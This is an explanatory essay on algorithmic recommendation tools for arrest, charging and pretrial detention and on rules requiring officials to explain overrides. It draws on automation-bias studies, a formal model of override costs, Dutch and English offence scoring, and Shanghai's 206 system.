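# Machine recommendations for arrest, charging and detention, and the duty to explain overrides

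## Legal thresholds, machine recommendations and overrides

Police forces, prosecutors and courts in several countries use software that helps them decide whom to arrest, charge or hold in custody before trial. Some systems check a case file against a list of required evidence. Others add up points for a person's record and circumstances, or estimate the probability that the person will offend again or miss a court date. Many also recommend what the official should do. The official can normally depart from the recommendation, which is called an override. Some agencies let officials override freely, while others impose a duty to explain, which requires officials to record or state their reasons, usually for an override and sometimes also for following the system.

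The usual argument for requiring officials to explain overrides is that writing down reasons makes them think harder and leaves a record that a supervisor, a judge or the defendant can examine. The opposing worry is that if only overrides need reasons, agreeing with the machine becomes the safe choice whatever the merits of the case, because overriding it takes extra time and exposes the official to scrutiny. Much of the evidence on this question comes from related decisions about bail, immigration detention and police protection for victims of domestic violence. None of these is a decision to arrest or charge anyone, but they show how override rules work in practice.

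### What the law requires before arrest, charge and detention

A threshold is the level of evidence, seriousness or risk at which the law or an agency's own rules allow or call for a step such as arrest. In the United States, an arrest requires probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect has committed a crime. Reasonable suspicion, a lower standard, permits only a brief stop. In England and Wales, reasonable grounds for suspicion can support an arrest, but the officer must also have reasonable grounds to think the arrest necessary. The word "arrest" has a different meaning in China, where it refers to a longer period of custody before trial that a prosecutor or a court must approve.

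When prosecutors decide whether to charge, they consider the likely outcome at trial. In England and Wales, they first apply an evidential test, which requires a realistic prospect of conviction, meaning that a court is more likely than not to convict. They then consider whether a prosecution is in the public interest. The formal minimum in American law is lower, at probable cause, but the federal Justice Department tells its prosecutors to proceed only if the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict.

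Pretrial detention depends mostly on whether the defendant might flee or endanger others. Under the federal Bail Reform Act of 1984, an American judge may detain a defendant as a flight risk or a danger only if no condition of release would reasonably assure the defendant's return to court and the safety of other people. The English Bail Act of 1976 allows detention if there are substantial grounds for believing that the defendant would abscond, offend or interfere with witnesses.

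Arrest and charge depend chiefly on what happened and what a prosecutor can prove, and statistics about other people are weak evidence of either. Detention depends on a forecast, which is why prediction tools became established there. The law sets no numerical threshold for any of these decisions. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the US Supreme Court declined to turn probable cause into a percentage. Whoever builds a system has to choose a threshold, and that is a policy choice even when an engineer makes it while setting a default.

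### Three ways to encode a threshold

The most literal method is a checklist. For a hypothetical burglary charge, the software might check for proof of entry, proof that the owner had not allowed it, evidence tying the suspect to the scene, and a record of the interview. If an item is missing, the system flags the file. This has the advantage that the official can see exactly what the system requires. But this kind of checklist records only whether evidence exists, so a coerced confession meets the "confession" requirement as well as a voluntary one does, unless somebody has added another item to detect coercion. A strong but unusual case can also fail because it lacks a standard document.

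In a points score, the designers assign points to facts such as the current charge, earlier convictions and missed court dates. The total falls into a band, such as release up to 6, supervision from 7 to 11 and detention from 12. Anyone can check the sum by hand. The cut-offs determine the legal consequence of a total. If an agency lowers the detention cut-off from 12 to 10, more people stay in custody although nothing about them has changed. The points may come from a statistical study, from negotiation in a committee, or from both, so a high total may reflect only the committee's view that the offence was grave, not a high measured risk.

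In the third method, a statistical model fitted to past cases estimates the chance of a defined event, such as a new arrest before trial, and a separate rule converts that estimate into a recommendation. The predicted event is often a proxy for the one that matters legally. A new arrest, for example, does not necessarily mean that the person is a danger to the public, and whether one occurs depends partly on where the police patrol.

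### Prediction and recommendation

People can test a prediction against what happens, at least over many cases. If a model gives each defendant in a group a 15% chance of misconduct on release, about 15 in 100 of them should commit misconduct if released. A recommendation to release or detain also involves a judgment about whether it is worse to release someone who then commits misconduct or to detain someone who would not have.

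Suppose an official considers a wrongful release, where the defendant goes on to offend or abscond, four times as bad as the needless detention of someone who would have behaved. If the probability of misconduct is p and the harm of a needless detention is 1, the expected harm is 4p for release and 1 − p for detention. The two are equal at p = 0.20, so the official detains above 0.20 and releases below it. If both mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.50. If a wrongful release is nine times as bad, it is 0.10. Officials who agree that a defendant's probability of misconduct is 0.15 would therefore release the defendant under the first two sets of values and detain them under the third.

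An official can therefore depart from a recommendation for two reasons. She may have information the model lacks, for instance that the defendant's brother has just agreed to take him in, and so think the prediction is too high. Or she may accept the prediction but disagree with whoever set the cut-off about how to weigh the possible mistakes. A form with a single box for "override" does not record which reason applied.

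### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and accountability

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces it to the user, the technical design and the organisation around them. A duty to explain overrides is an organisational factor.

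Much of the early experimental work came out of aviation. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two errors. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. An error of commission is following the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence from other sources. A prosecutor makes the first error by overlooking a gap in the evidence because the software did not flag it, and the second by charging because the software recommended it, despite contrary evidence in the file.

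In her first experiment, 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons as they passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

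The students put the aid's reliability at about 82%, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the machine does not explain their errors. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. An agency that looked only at total accuracy would therefore keep the aid and might never notice the new errors that came with it.

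A second experiment tested remedies like those institutions tend to use. Skitka assigned 144 students to work alone or in pairs, varied their training, and for half of them added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid. Neither the second person nor the prompt made a difference to either kind of error. Students told in training that they must check every instruction made an average of 3.31 errors of commission out of six, against 3.84 under ordinary training, a difference that was not significant. Only training that described automation bias helped. It reduced errors of commission to 2.59 but did not reduce errors of omission.

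Students pressing buttons within seconds differ greatly from a prosecutor reviewing a file. The simulator's gauges were also perfectly accurate, so students could find the right answer by checking them, but no such gauge exists for a defendant's future conduct. Still, merely instructing the students to verify failed, which is a problem for rules whose main safeguard is an official under orders to check. The scholar Ben Green bases a wider critique of human oversight on the finding that people are poor at this kind of supervision.

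In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Checking the aid would improve both. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers parallel studies of students and professional pilots, similarly reports that participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors.

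Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on pilots in a simulated cockpit had no significant effect. A difference appeared only when they grouped the pilots afterwards by how accountable the pilots said they felt. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments. If so, a rule that imposes accountability would not make the other pilots conscientious.

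In his master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) could find only two published studies of accountability in work with automation, including the 2000 experiment. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, except among students whom the experimenters made accountable. In his own experiment, Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner. Those who expected an interview afterwards differed from the rest in their scores and in how much they shared, but he calls the result inconclusive.

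Wilkins also draws on a broader review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people know before they decide that they will have to justify themselves, and when they do not know what their audience thinks. A duty to explain overrides can meet the first condition but often fails the second, because the official knows who will read the explanation and that the reader's agency chose the system and its cut-offs. A more basic difference is that the students in 2000 were accountable for accuracy and did well by catching the aid's mistakes, while an official who is accountable only for overrides can do well by never overriding the system.

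Officials can also err in the opposite direction through algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgment. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who found that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that people penalise an algorithm more heavily than a human adviser for the same imperfection. They suggest that accountability could strengthen this tendency, because people who expect scrutiny look harder at an adviser's faults. So a duty to explain need not push every official towards the machine, because one who must give reasons for *following* a system with a known error rate might prefer to ignore it.

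### When an override has a price

Automation bias is a failure of attention or judgment. An official who defers, by contrast, knowingly follows a bad recommendation because doing so is safer for the official. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model deference formally in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In the model, a designer chooses how an algorithm makes recommendations. A decision-maker, such as a judge, sees the recommendation, adds private information (for example, what the defendant said in court), and then picks the safe action, detention, or the risky one, release. The recommendation changes the judge's estimate of the risk. It also makes one of the two actions worse for her personally, for reasons unrelated to the risk.

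The official in the earlier example assigns a loss of 4 to a mistaken release and 1 to a mistaken detention, which gives her a cut-off of 0.20. Suppose every override adds a loss of 0.5 in paperwork, awkward questions or worry. After a "release" recommendation, her expected loss from detention is 1 − p + 0.5, so she detains only if p is above (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 4) = 0.30. After a "detain" recommendation, the extra loss applies to release instead, and the cut-off drops to (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 4) = 0.10.

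Suppose she estimates a defendant's risk at 0.15 after taking everything into account, including what she learned from the recommendation. The expected loss is 0.60 from release and 0.85 from detention, so she should release him. But if the system has recommended detention, overriding it raises her expected loss from release to 1.10, so she detains him. When her estimate is between 0.10 and 0.30, the recommendation decides the case.

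Her cut-off depends on when the cost falls and on which overrides attract it:

| When an override costs the official 0.5 | Detains above, after "release" | Detains above, after "detain" |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Every time | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Only if the override proves wrong | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Every time, but only for releases against "detain" | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The third row shows the main version of the model, in which the official is penalised only when she overrides the advice and turns out to be wrong. This fits the fear of blame. A flat penalty for every override better fits a duty to explain, since she must write her reasons however the case ends. It also moves the lower cut-off further, because most low-risk defendants behave after release and a penalty for mistakes would seldom apply to overrides in their cases. If the flat penalty is large enough, the official follows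 advice that she knows is wrong. With the numbers used here, any flat penalty above 1 leads her to detain everyone the system marks for detention, even a person she is certain would behave.

Judges are probably also blamed more for releasing someone against advice who then commits a crime than for detaining someone who would have behaved, because only the first mistake becomes visible. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore expect the pressure against releasing to be stronger than the pressure against detaining. The economist Alex Albright has tested the blame explanation on bail decisions in Kentucky.

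In the basic model, making recommendations harder to override can only make decisions worse, because officials then make less use of what they know and the machine does not. The damage is greatest in uncertain cases. If overriding is very hard and the official's private information is much better than the machine's, giving no recommendation can be the better policy. The paper suggests issuing less often whichever recommendation is harder to override, and giving none in borderline cases. It also finds that once an official can see the full risk estimate, an explicit recommendation adds no information and only distorts the decision, though a label such as "high risk" may still act as a recommendation.

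The analysis so far assumes that the official and the designer agree on how bad each of the two mistakes is. If they disagree, McLaughlin and Spiess accept that pressure to follow the recommendation can improve decisions from the designer's point of view. Suppose that the legislature accepts the ratio of 4 to 1, but a cautious judge treats a wrongful release as nine times as bad as a needless detention. Without any pressure, she detains when the risk is above 0.10. If detaining against a "release" recommendation imposes a burden that she considers as bad as one needless detention, her threshold rises to 0.20, which is the legislature's threshold. A duty to explain can be a reasonable way to do this, provided that it applies to the overrides that the legislature has reason to distrust. The model does not show how large the burden is in practice. It may be negligible if an official only has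 to choose a reason from a drop-down menu, and heavy if the official faces a hearing before a sceptical supervisor.

### Why agreement rates mislead

The override rate, the share of recommendations that officials do not follow, is the easiest figure for agencies to produce. A low rate does not prove that officials defer to the system, because officials who are usually competent and a system that is usually right would mostly reach the same answer independently.

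Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 60 are wrong, and each overrides 50, for an agreement rate of 95%. The first office overrides only wrong recommendations, so it follows just 10 wrong ones. The second overrides only sound recommendations, so it follows all 60 wrong ones. The second office combines deference, or at least inattention, with what looks like algorithm aversion, but its agreement rate is the same as the first office's.

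The rate at which officials accept wrong recommendations is more informative, but it needs a baseline. If an office accepts 30 of the 60 wrong recommendations, and its officials would have made the same 30 mistakes without the system, the machine has done no harm. If they would have made only 5 of those mistakes, it has caused the other 25. Skitka's comparison of 2.44 missed events with 0.18 includes a baseline, because both groups faced the same six events. Her figure of 3.92 wrong instructions followed has none, because students without an aid had no instructions to follow.

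Courts and police forces seldom collect such a baseline. They could get one by showing the recommendation in a random selection of cases and withholding it in the rest. They could also have officials record a provisional decision before seeing the machine's advice, though this changes the behaviour under study. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments in which people followed an algorithm less when they had first committed to a view of their own, a sign of anchoring, the influence of a first number or proposal on a later judgment.

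Even with a perfect baseline, it is hard to know which recommendations were wrong. Court records eventually show what happened after someone was released, but nobody observes what a detained person would have done if released. Researchers have to infer it from similar people whom other judges released.

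## Offence scores that guide charging in the Netherlands and England

Prosecutors in the Netherlands and police officers in England and Wales have used points tables to choose between a charge and a milder response. The tables start from the offence and forecast nothing, so no later event can show that a recommendation was wrong. They also have little to do with evidence, because officials mostly use them once they think they can prove the offence. Shanghai's checklists, by contrast, test whether the file contains the required proof.

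### From base points to a penalty in the Netherlands

The Dutch prosecution service, the Openbaar Ministerie, called its scoring rules the Polaris guidelines and built them into a decision-support program called BOS. The points method already appears in *Kader voor strafvordering* (2008), published in the government gazette, the Staatscourant. The last version, the Openbaar Ministerie's *Aanwijzing Kader voor Strafvordering* (2013), applied from January 2014 until the end of February 2015.

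The service wanted comparable offences to bring comparable penalties, regardless of where they happened or who assessed them. Its earlier guidelines had defined their terms loosely and had seldom given concrete amounts. Under Polaris, a local project could step up enforcement against an offence but could not set its own penalties for it.

An assessor first identified the base offence, which is the offence in its plainest form, and started with the points assigned to it. Circumstances that the service considered equally serious in any offence, such as an injury or the use of a weapon, added a fixed number of points. Others, such as a discriminatory motive or a randomly chosen victim, added a percentage, so they added more points to a serious offence than to a minor one. The assessor then applied further percentages for legal features, such as whether the offence was only attempted, and finally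 for repeat offending.

The assessor next converted these penalty points into sanction points. The first 180 counted in full, the next 360 at half their value and the rest at a quarter, so that a string of petty offences would not add up to an outsized punishment. A total of 300 penalty points thus became 240 sanction points. (Serious, environmental and economic offences did not get this discount.) In 2014 each sanction point was worth a fine of €36, two hours of community service or a day in prison, and for ordinary and traffic offences the total also determined the type of penalty:

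| Sanction points | Recommended outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | Fine from the prosecutor |
| Over 20, up to 30 | Fine or community service from the prosecutor |
| Over 30, up to 90 | Community service from the prosecutor |
| Over 90, up to 120 | Summons, with a demand for community service |
| Over 120 | Summons, with a demand for prison |

When the score was 90 points or lower, the prosecutor could normally settle the case without a judge, usually through a penalty order that the suspect could contest in court.

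For example, the guideline in the Staatscourant (2011) gives 10 base points for driving a motor vehicle with 235 to 350 micrograms of alcohol per litre of breath, and proportionately more above that. A point was then worth €29, so a first offender at 300 micrograms, with nothing else against him, faced a fine of €290. For most offences a repeat added a percentage, but for drink-driving a rule from the Openbaar Ministerie (2009) added a flat four points if the driver had a similar case in the previous five years. That made 14 points, or €406 before rounding. Neither total was enough by itself to bring the driver before a judge.

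The higher cut-offs had larger consequences. At 120 points the recommendation was 240 hours of community service, and at 121 it was 121 days in prison. If an assault carries 60 base points, an injury adds 20, and the random choice of victim adds 25%, the total is 100. (These three figures are invented, but the method is the official one.) The prosecutor then summons the suspect and asks for 200 hours of community service. If a repeat offence adds another 50%, the total is 150 and the demand becomes 150 days in prison.

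The government could also increase every fine by raising the value of a point, without changing any offence's score. On the justice minister's instructions, that value rose from €25 to €29 in January 2011 (Staatscourant, 2010). By 2014, after further increases, the fine for a 10-point offence was €360, up from €250 before 2011.

### What BOS left to the assessor

The score was supposed to be only the first phase of an assessment. In the second, the assessor decided whether the national starting point suited the case, and had to give reasons for departing from it. The Openbaar Ministerie wanted these reasons both to make the assessment explicit and to evaluate and maintain the guidelines. If assessors kept overriding a score for the same reason, the service could add a question or change a number. The framework did not require assessors to give reasons for accepting the score.

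The calculation omitted some relevant facts. In environmental and economic cases, the score included a rough measure of ability to pay, based on the size of the business. The service left this out for individuals because it considered the subject too complex. A poor suspect could therefore get a lower fine on that ground only if an assessor noticed the problem and was willing to write down a reason. BOS included questions to establish whether a statute ruled out community service, but none about the other obstacles that the framework listed, such as an addiction or psychiatric condition that would stop the suspect from doing the work.

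The service took more care with facts that had a field but were missing from the file. The assessor had to ask for them, and if reasonable efforts to get them failed, each guideline set a default answer that favoured the suspect.

The program could also retain outdated policy. In assault cases, the field for the victim's injury could still count against community service because of earlier instructions. A statute that took effect in January 2012 restricted community service for serious offences but not for ordinary assault. The service removed the outdated code on 1 April, according to the Openbaar Ministerie's *Beleidsregels OM* (2012). For three months, an assessor who relied on the field could have ruled out a penalty that the new law allowed.

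### Why the Dutch dropped the points

The prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie) abolished BOS/Polaris on 1 March 2015 and replaced it with short guidelines meant to give prosecutors more discretion. Its *Aanwijzing kader voor strafvordering en OM-afdoeningen* (2015) called the system dated and gave several reasons for the change: crime and public attitudes had changed, victims had a stronger position in criminal proceedings, and prosecutors had a wider choice of sanctions to fit to the individual. Most cases also now went through a fast procedure in which a prosecutor consulted the other agencies involved and usually decided within seven days of arrest, sometimes within six hours.

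The new method still begins with a national starting point for each offence and keeps some of the old calculations. For example, a first repeat within five years normally adds 50%. The prosecutor then adapts the result to the case, and may consider matters that no guideline lists, including the suspect's job or studies, advice from the probation service and the effect on the neighbourhood. The old discount for high totals has gone, so the prosecutor has to notice and correct an unreasonably harsh penalty when several percentages together produce one.

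The service's explanation is good evidence that it wanted more individual judgment in charging and sentencing demands, but it does not show whether BOS had suppressed that judgment. The service did not claim that the old scores had led to unjust results or that assessors had followed them too readily, and it cited no override rate.

Prosecutors must also now justify their decision and the penalty they demand, whether or not they depart from the guideline. The Openbaar Ministerie cites a 2010 Supreme Court ruling for the narrower rule that departures need reasons. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the pressure to follow the recommendation disappears if both choices require the same effort. That pressure may survive in practice, since a prosecutor with a few hours to decide can probably justify the standard penalty in a sentence and will need a paragraph for anything else.

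Overrides also became harder to count. Under Polaris, an override was a difference between the program's penalty and the assessor's. Now that every prosecutor is supposed to adjust the starting point, it is unclear which adjustments count as overrides. The service replaced the 2015 framework on 1 April 2019 with the Openbaar Ministerie's *Aanwijzing kader voor strafvordering meerderjarigen* (2019).

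### Gravity scores in England and Wales

The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) publishes gravity matrices for officers choosing between a charge and an out-of-court disposal. The mildest disposals are informal, such as community resolutions, in which the suspect accepts responsibility and makes amends, perhaps by apologising or repairing damage (Transform Justice, *Resolving crime without court*, 2026). Cautions are formal and require an admission of guilt.

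The matrix for children is a paper guide of about 60 pages. It replaced a 2013 version in September 2023, and the NPCC updated it in February 2025. The Youth Justice Legal Centre (YJLC), which supports lawyers who represent children, summarises the matrix's five scores in *The NPCC Child Gravity Matrix*. A score of 1 means no further action, 2 an informal disposal, 3 a youth caution, 4 a youth conditional caution and 5 normally a charge. A conditional caution comes with requirements such as attending a course, and a child who fails to meet them may be prosecuted for the original offence.

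Officers start from the score for the offence and raise or lower it. In the older matrix, aggravating and mitigating factors could move the score by one level, according to YJLC's *ACPO Gravity Matrix*. The current matrix, described in YJLC's *Child Gravity Matrix*, has separate tables for offence-specific factors, general factors and the child's vulnerability, which includes neurodiversity, adverse childhood experiences and being on a child protection plan. An officer who departs from the matrix's suggested outcome should record the reasons. YJLC's summary of the older matrix uses "must" instead of "should".

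In the matrix, the starting point for a child under 16 who possesses a knife is a youth caution or a youth conditional caution if nothing aggravates the offence. For the same offence at 16 or 17, it is a charge, the outcome attached to a score of 5, unless exceptional circumstances justify an out-of-court disposal. The officer then considers the circumstances and the child's vulnerability. However, the matrix does not define "exceptional", so an officer who wants to divert a 16-year-old has to argue for an exception without knowing what would qualify.

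YJLC's *Out of Court Disposals* (2025) describes a 16-year-old whom police caught with a knife. He answered "no comment" in his interview and was charged. His solicitor then told the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) that he had an autism diagnosis and that bullying had led him to carry the knife. The CPS decided that the public interest favoured diversion, and he received a youth conditional caution with work on knife crime. The vulnerability table now covers facts of this kind, but here they changed the outcome only after the solicitor supplied them. YJLC chose the case to show lawyers what representations can achieve, so it does not show how often officers miss such facts.

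Officers may still lack this information. YJLC's *The NPCC Child Gravity Matrix updated for 2025* (2025) criticises the NPCC for recommending, but not requiring, that they ask the local youth justice service for missing background. Without that background, the vulnerability table has little effect, and the child may lose the benefit of it. Under the Dutch default, a missing answer favoured the suspect. Since February 2025, police who send a child's case to the CPS have had to complete a form that gathers what the agencies know about the child, which should help in those cases.

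The 2025 version also keeps a rule for domestic abuse and hate crime that works as a partial one-way override. If there is enough evidence, police may not drop such a case on public interest grounds, but they can still choose between a caution and a charge. YJLC is worried about how this affects fights between siblings. If an officer thinks the best response to such a fight is to do nothing, no reason she records would permit it.

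For adults, Surrey Police refer to a separate NPCC matrix dated February 2019. According to the CPS's *Out of Court Resolutions*, a sergeant can offer an adult a conditional caution for most minor and mid-range offences, but only an officer of at least inspector rank can decide that a case has the exceptional circumstances needed to keep one of the most serious offences out of court.

### Consistency and individual judgment

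Supporters of offence scores can argue that they promote equal treatment. Two suspects who did the same thing in different parts of a country at least start from the same score, and a lawyer can check how an official got from that score to the outcome. YJLC encourages lawyers to use the child matrix in this way when they challenge a prosecution. The matrix also makes policy changes easy to see. Until September 2023, the starting point for a child caught with a small amount of cannabis was a youth caution or a conditional caution. The new matrix changed this to an informal disposal.

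Outcomes in England vary despite a common starting point. In September 2023 a panel reviewed youth knife cases that had ended in a charge, a conditional caution or "outcome 22", a form of no further action that can follow an educational course or similar activity. The panel wanted to understand differences in approach so that the local force could make its policy more consistent, according to Avon and Somerset PCC's *Out of Court Disposals Scrutiny Panel* (2023). YJLC also reports that forces apply outcome 22 unevenly. One reason may be that it does not count as a positive result in their performance figures, an incentive unrelated to the gravity of the offence.

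These observations do not show that the scores failed, since outcomes might have varied more without them. They also do not give an override rate, which a panel cannot calculate from a mix of cases picked for discussion. Panels can, however, read individual decisions and assess whether the explanation is sound. The Avon and Somerset selection usefully included charges, because a panel that looked only at diverted children would miss cases where an officer charged a child because charging was the standard response.

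A scoring system can also produce results that are consistent but wrong. The law reform charity JUSTICE criticised the older youth matrix for giving robbery a 4, which meant mandatory referral to the CPS, while trespass with intent to commit a sexual offence got a 3 and could end in a caution. Officers who followed that ranking would have treated like cases alike but repeated the same questionable judgment across the country. Requiring officers to explain overrides could expose such a problem if they objected to the ranking and somebody collected their objections, as the Dutch service planned to do, but not if they found it easier to accept the score.

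Critics also fear that officials will follow the score by default and treat the individual assessment as a formality. The Youth Justice Board, which oversees youth justice in England and Wales, warned that officials should use the child matrix as "a guide, not a rigid rulebook", as quoted by YJLC. This is harder because both the Dutch and the English methods give officials a score before asking whether it suits the person, which can anchor their judgment to that score. California's two-step charging review instead has prosecutors form their own view first. Researchers could measure the effect by giving officers identical files with different starting scores and comparing the outcomes they choose.

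## Shanghai's 206 system for arrest, prosecution and sentencing

Shanghai's police, prosecutors and courts share software that compares a case file with a list of the evidence required for the suspected offence. It also assesses whether the suspect should be in custody and proposes a sentence. People usually call it the 206 system, after 6 February 2017, the date the central authorities assigned Shanghai to build it. Chinese law divides the decisions the system supports differently from English or American law, starting with arrest.

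### What arrest means in China

In China, a suspect's initial detention by police is called criminal detention. Police normally have up to seven days to ask the procuratorate, the state prosecution service, to approve an arrest, or up to 30 days if they suspect the person of offending repeatedly, in several places or as part of a gang. A prosecutor then has seven days to decide, so the arrest can come up to 37 days after detention begins. An arrest allows the authorities to hold the suspect for months more while they investigate and prepare for trial.

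Article 81 of the Criminal Procedure Law sets three conditions for arrest. There must be evidence that a crime took place and that the suspect committed it, the suspect must face a possible prison sentence, and bail must not be enough to prevent what the law calls social danger. Social danger means that the suspect might commit another crime, threaten national security or public order, tamper with evidence or witnesses, take revenge on a victim or informant, or try to flee or commit suicide. Prosecutors must also consider whether the suspect has confessed and accepted punishment.

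The third condition does not apply in some cases. If there is enough evidence, prosecutors must approve the arrest of anyone who faces ten years or more in prison. The same applies to anyone who faces a prison term of any length and either has committed an intentional crime before or has no established identity.

The law also imposed a duty to explain before the software existed. Under Article 90, a prosecutor who refuses to approve an arrest must give the police reasons, and the police can demand a reconsideration and then appeal to the procuratorate at the next level. Approving an arrest requires no such explanation, so refusing is already more work, whatever a machine recommends. Since 2019 the same prosecutor has normally handled both the arrest review and the charge, so an early opinion of the case can carry over into the charging decision.

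### The argument from wrongful convictions

Chinese officials presented the system mainly as a defence against wrongful convictions. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China*, official media reports on the launch blamed such convictions on evidence that was weak, illegal or insufficiently examined, and on differences between the people handling cases. More than 400 officials from the courts, the procuratorate and the police advised about 300 staff of iFlyTek, the technology company that developed the software with the Shanghai High People's Court. Cui Yadong, who headed that court when the project began, names core technology, judicial data and judicial experts as the project's three key elements (Cui, 2020, in *The Main Functions of the 206 System*).

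Officials had good reason to worry. In 2010 a court in Henan province cleared Zhao Zuohai, who had spent 11 years in custody for murder, after the neighbour he was supposed to have killed came home alive. Police had tortured Zhao into confessing, and nobody had established whose body they had found. A checklist could catch an omission like that while police can still look for the missing evidence and before a prosecutor has committed to the case. It applies the same test to every file, and officials can usually check easily whether a document that the software reports as missing is in the file.

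Zhao's case also shows the limits of this approach, because a software warning would have added nothing to what prosecutors already knew. According to Chinese press reports at the time, they had noticed the problem with the body and sent the file back, but local officials later pushed the case to trial.

The Oxford Institute also cites a 2019 report in which a Shanghai police officer claimed that the software made it impossible for police to fabricate or omit evidence. This claim is overstated, because a false statement can be signed and agree with everything else in the file. Pressure to remove contradictions could even encourage officers to make witnesses' statements match.

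The system's scope grew. In December 2017 Shanghai's courts were testing it to find holes and contradictions in evidence, according to Caixin Global's *Could AI Transform China’s Legal System?* (2017). Four years after the launch, the state magazine Beijing Review said it also gave sentencing advice. The system is now in its fourth version, and several other provinces have adopted similar systems from iFlyTek. Guo and Yang (2025), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China’s Criminal Justice System*, describe it as part of a nationwide movement, driven by national policy, in which courts and procuratorates built their own platforms.

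### A theft case in the 206 system

Suppose police suspect Li, a 24-year-old delivery rider with no criminal record, of taking a phone worth 4,000 yuan from a café table. The system first compares the file with the evidence standard for theft. It might check for the victim's statement, an appraisal of the phone's value, the café's camera footage, a record of how police traced Li, and his own account. It also checks individual pieces of evidence, such as whether Li signed the record of his interrogation and whether two officers conducted it, as the law requires.

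The software also checks the chain of evidence, meaning whether the items support one another and together prove the offence. If the victim noticed the phone was gone at eight but the footage shows Li at the table at nine, the software should flag a contradiction. A person then has to find out whether the victim or the camera's clock was wrong.

The review of the arrest conditions comes next. The phone's value puts Li above the usual minimum for theft, which each province sets between 1,000 and 3,000 yuan, and he could get up to three years. But imprisonment in Chinese law starts at six months, and shorter custodial terms count as a lesser punishment. Li therefore seems to meet the second condition for arrest if the system predicts eight months, but he does not if it predicts four. A sentencing tool can thus influence, long before trial, whether a suspect stays in custody.

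Social danger is harder to encode because the dangers listed in Article 81 have little in common, and bail conditions work better against some than others. Surrendering a passport makes flight harder but does not protect a witness. A prosecutor who saw only a high total score could not tell which danger had produced it or whether bail would be enough to prevent it, which is the legal test.

The score also depends on which facts the designers chose. If they treated a permanent local address and a steady employer as signs that a suspect would turn up for trial, Li, who rents a room and works through an app, would look like a flight risk, as would many other migrant workers. If he had a conviction for an intentional assault and now faced prison, the score would make no difference, because arrest would be mandatory.

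In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, the legal scholars Wanqiang Wu and Xifen Lin describe how the system proposes a sentence. It was trained on past verdicts and uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him. It also shows the prosecutor past cases that it identifies as similar. If judges have treated people like Li too harshly in the past, the proposed sentence will probably be too harsh as well.

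The prosecutor may then use the proposal to negotiate. About 87% of Chinese criminal cases go through a plea leniency procedure, in which suspects who confess and accept punishment can receive a lighter sentence. Wu and Lin explain that a prosecutor may show the defendant the predicted range and offer the lower end in return for a guilty plea. Li would find it hard to contest that range, because defence lawyers have no access to the system, cannot challenge its algorithms and often do not know that prosecutors are using it. If the system had matched Li with professional phone thieves, his lawyer would not be able to see the mistake.

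### What prosecutors and police ordered in 2026

Two procurement documents for 2026 describe software that overlaps with the 206 system, although neither names the system. They show what the agencies ordered, but not that the software works or that officials use it as intended.

The first is the Shanghai People's Procuratorate's *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求*, a specification for upgrading the language-model system that its prosecutors use. The supplier must finish by 31 July 2027 and process more than 20 million pages of old case files. The upgrade covers first-instance prosecutions for twelve offences, including theft, fraud, dangerous driving, intentional injury and drug crimes. For each case, the software should extract the facts, link them to the supporting documents, list doubts and contradictions, and draft a review report with a section for the prosecutor's opinion. At least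 90% of its answers must be accurate, but the specification gives no method for measuring accuracy.

A prosecutor reviews the software's conclusions and confirms them, which locks the text unless the prosecutor cancels the confirmation. Before confirming, the prosecutor can rewrite anything, but editing the machine's text disables its source links until the prosecutor runs the analysis again. This is sensible, since a passage that supported the original wording may not support the new one, but it makes disagreement less convenient. A prosecutor who accepts the summary of Li's interrogation keeps a link to the exact passage, while one who corrects it must do without the link or run a new analysis, which may repeat the mistake. This is a small example of the burden of overriding in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. The specification has no field for giving reasons for editing or confirming the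 text.

Prosecutors can also select documents and write their own instructions to the model, revising them repeatedly before adding the result to the evidence analysis. This would help a prosecutor examine a doubtful point, but it would also let one who had already decided to charge reword the request until the summary fitted that decision.

Other functions check the police. The procuratorate ordered 22 checks on investigations, including checks for custody beyond the legal limit and failure to take a detainee to a detention centre within 24 hours. One looks for interrogation records so similar that an officer may have copied and pasted them. This check directly addresses the danger of coordinated statements, and it fits the officials' argument about wrongful convictions better than anything else in the specification.

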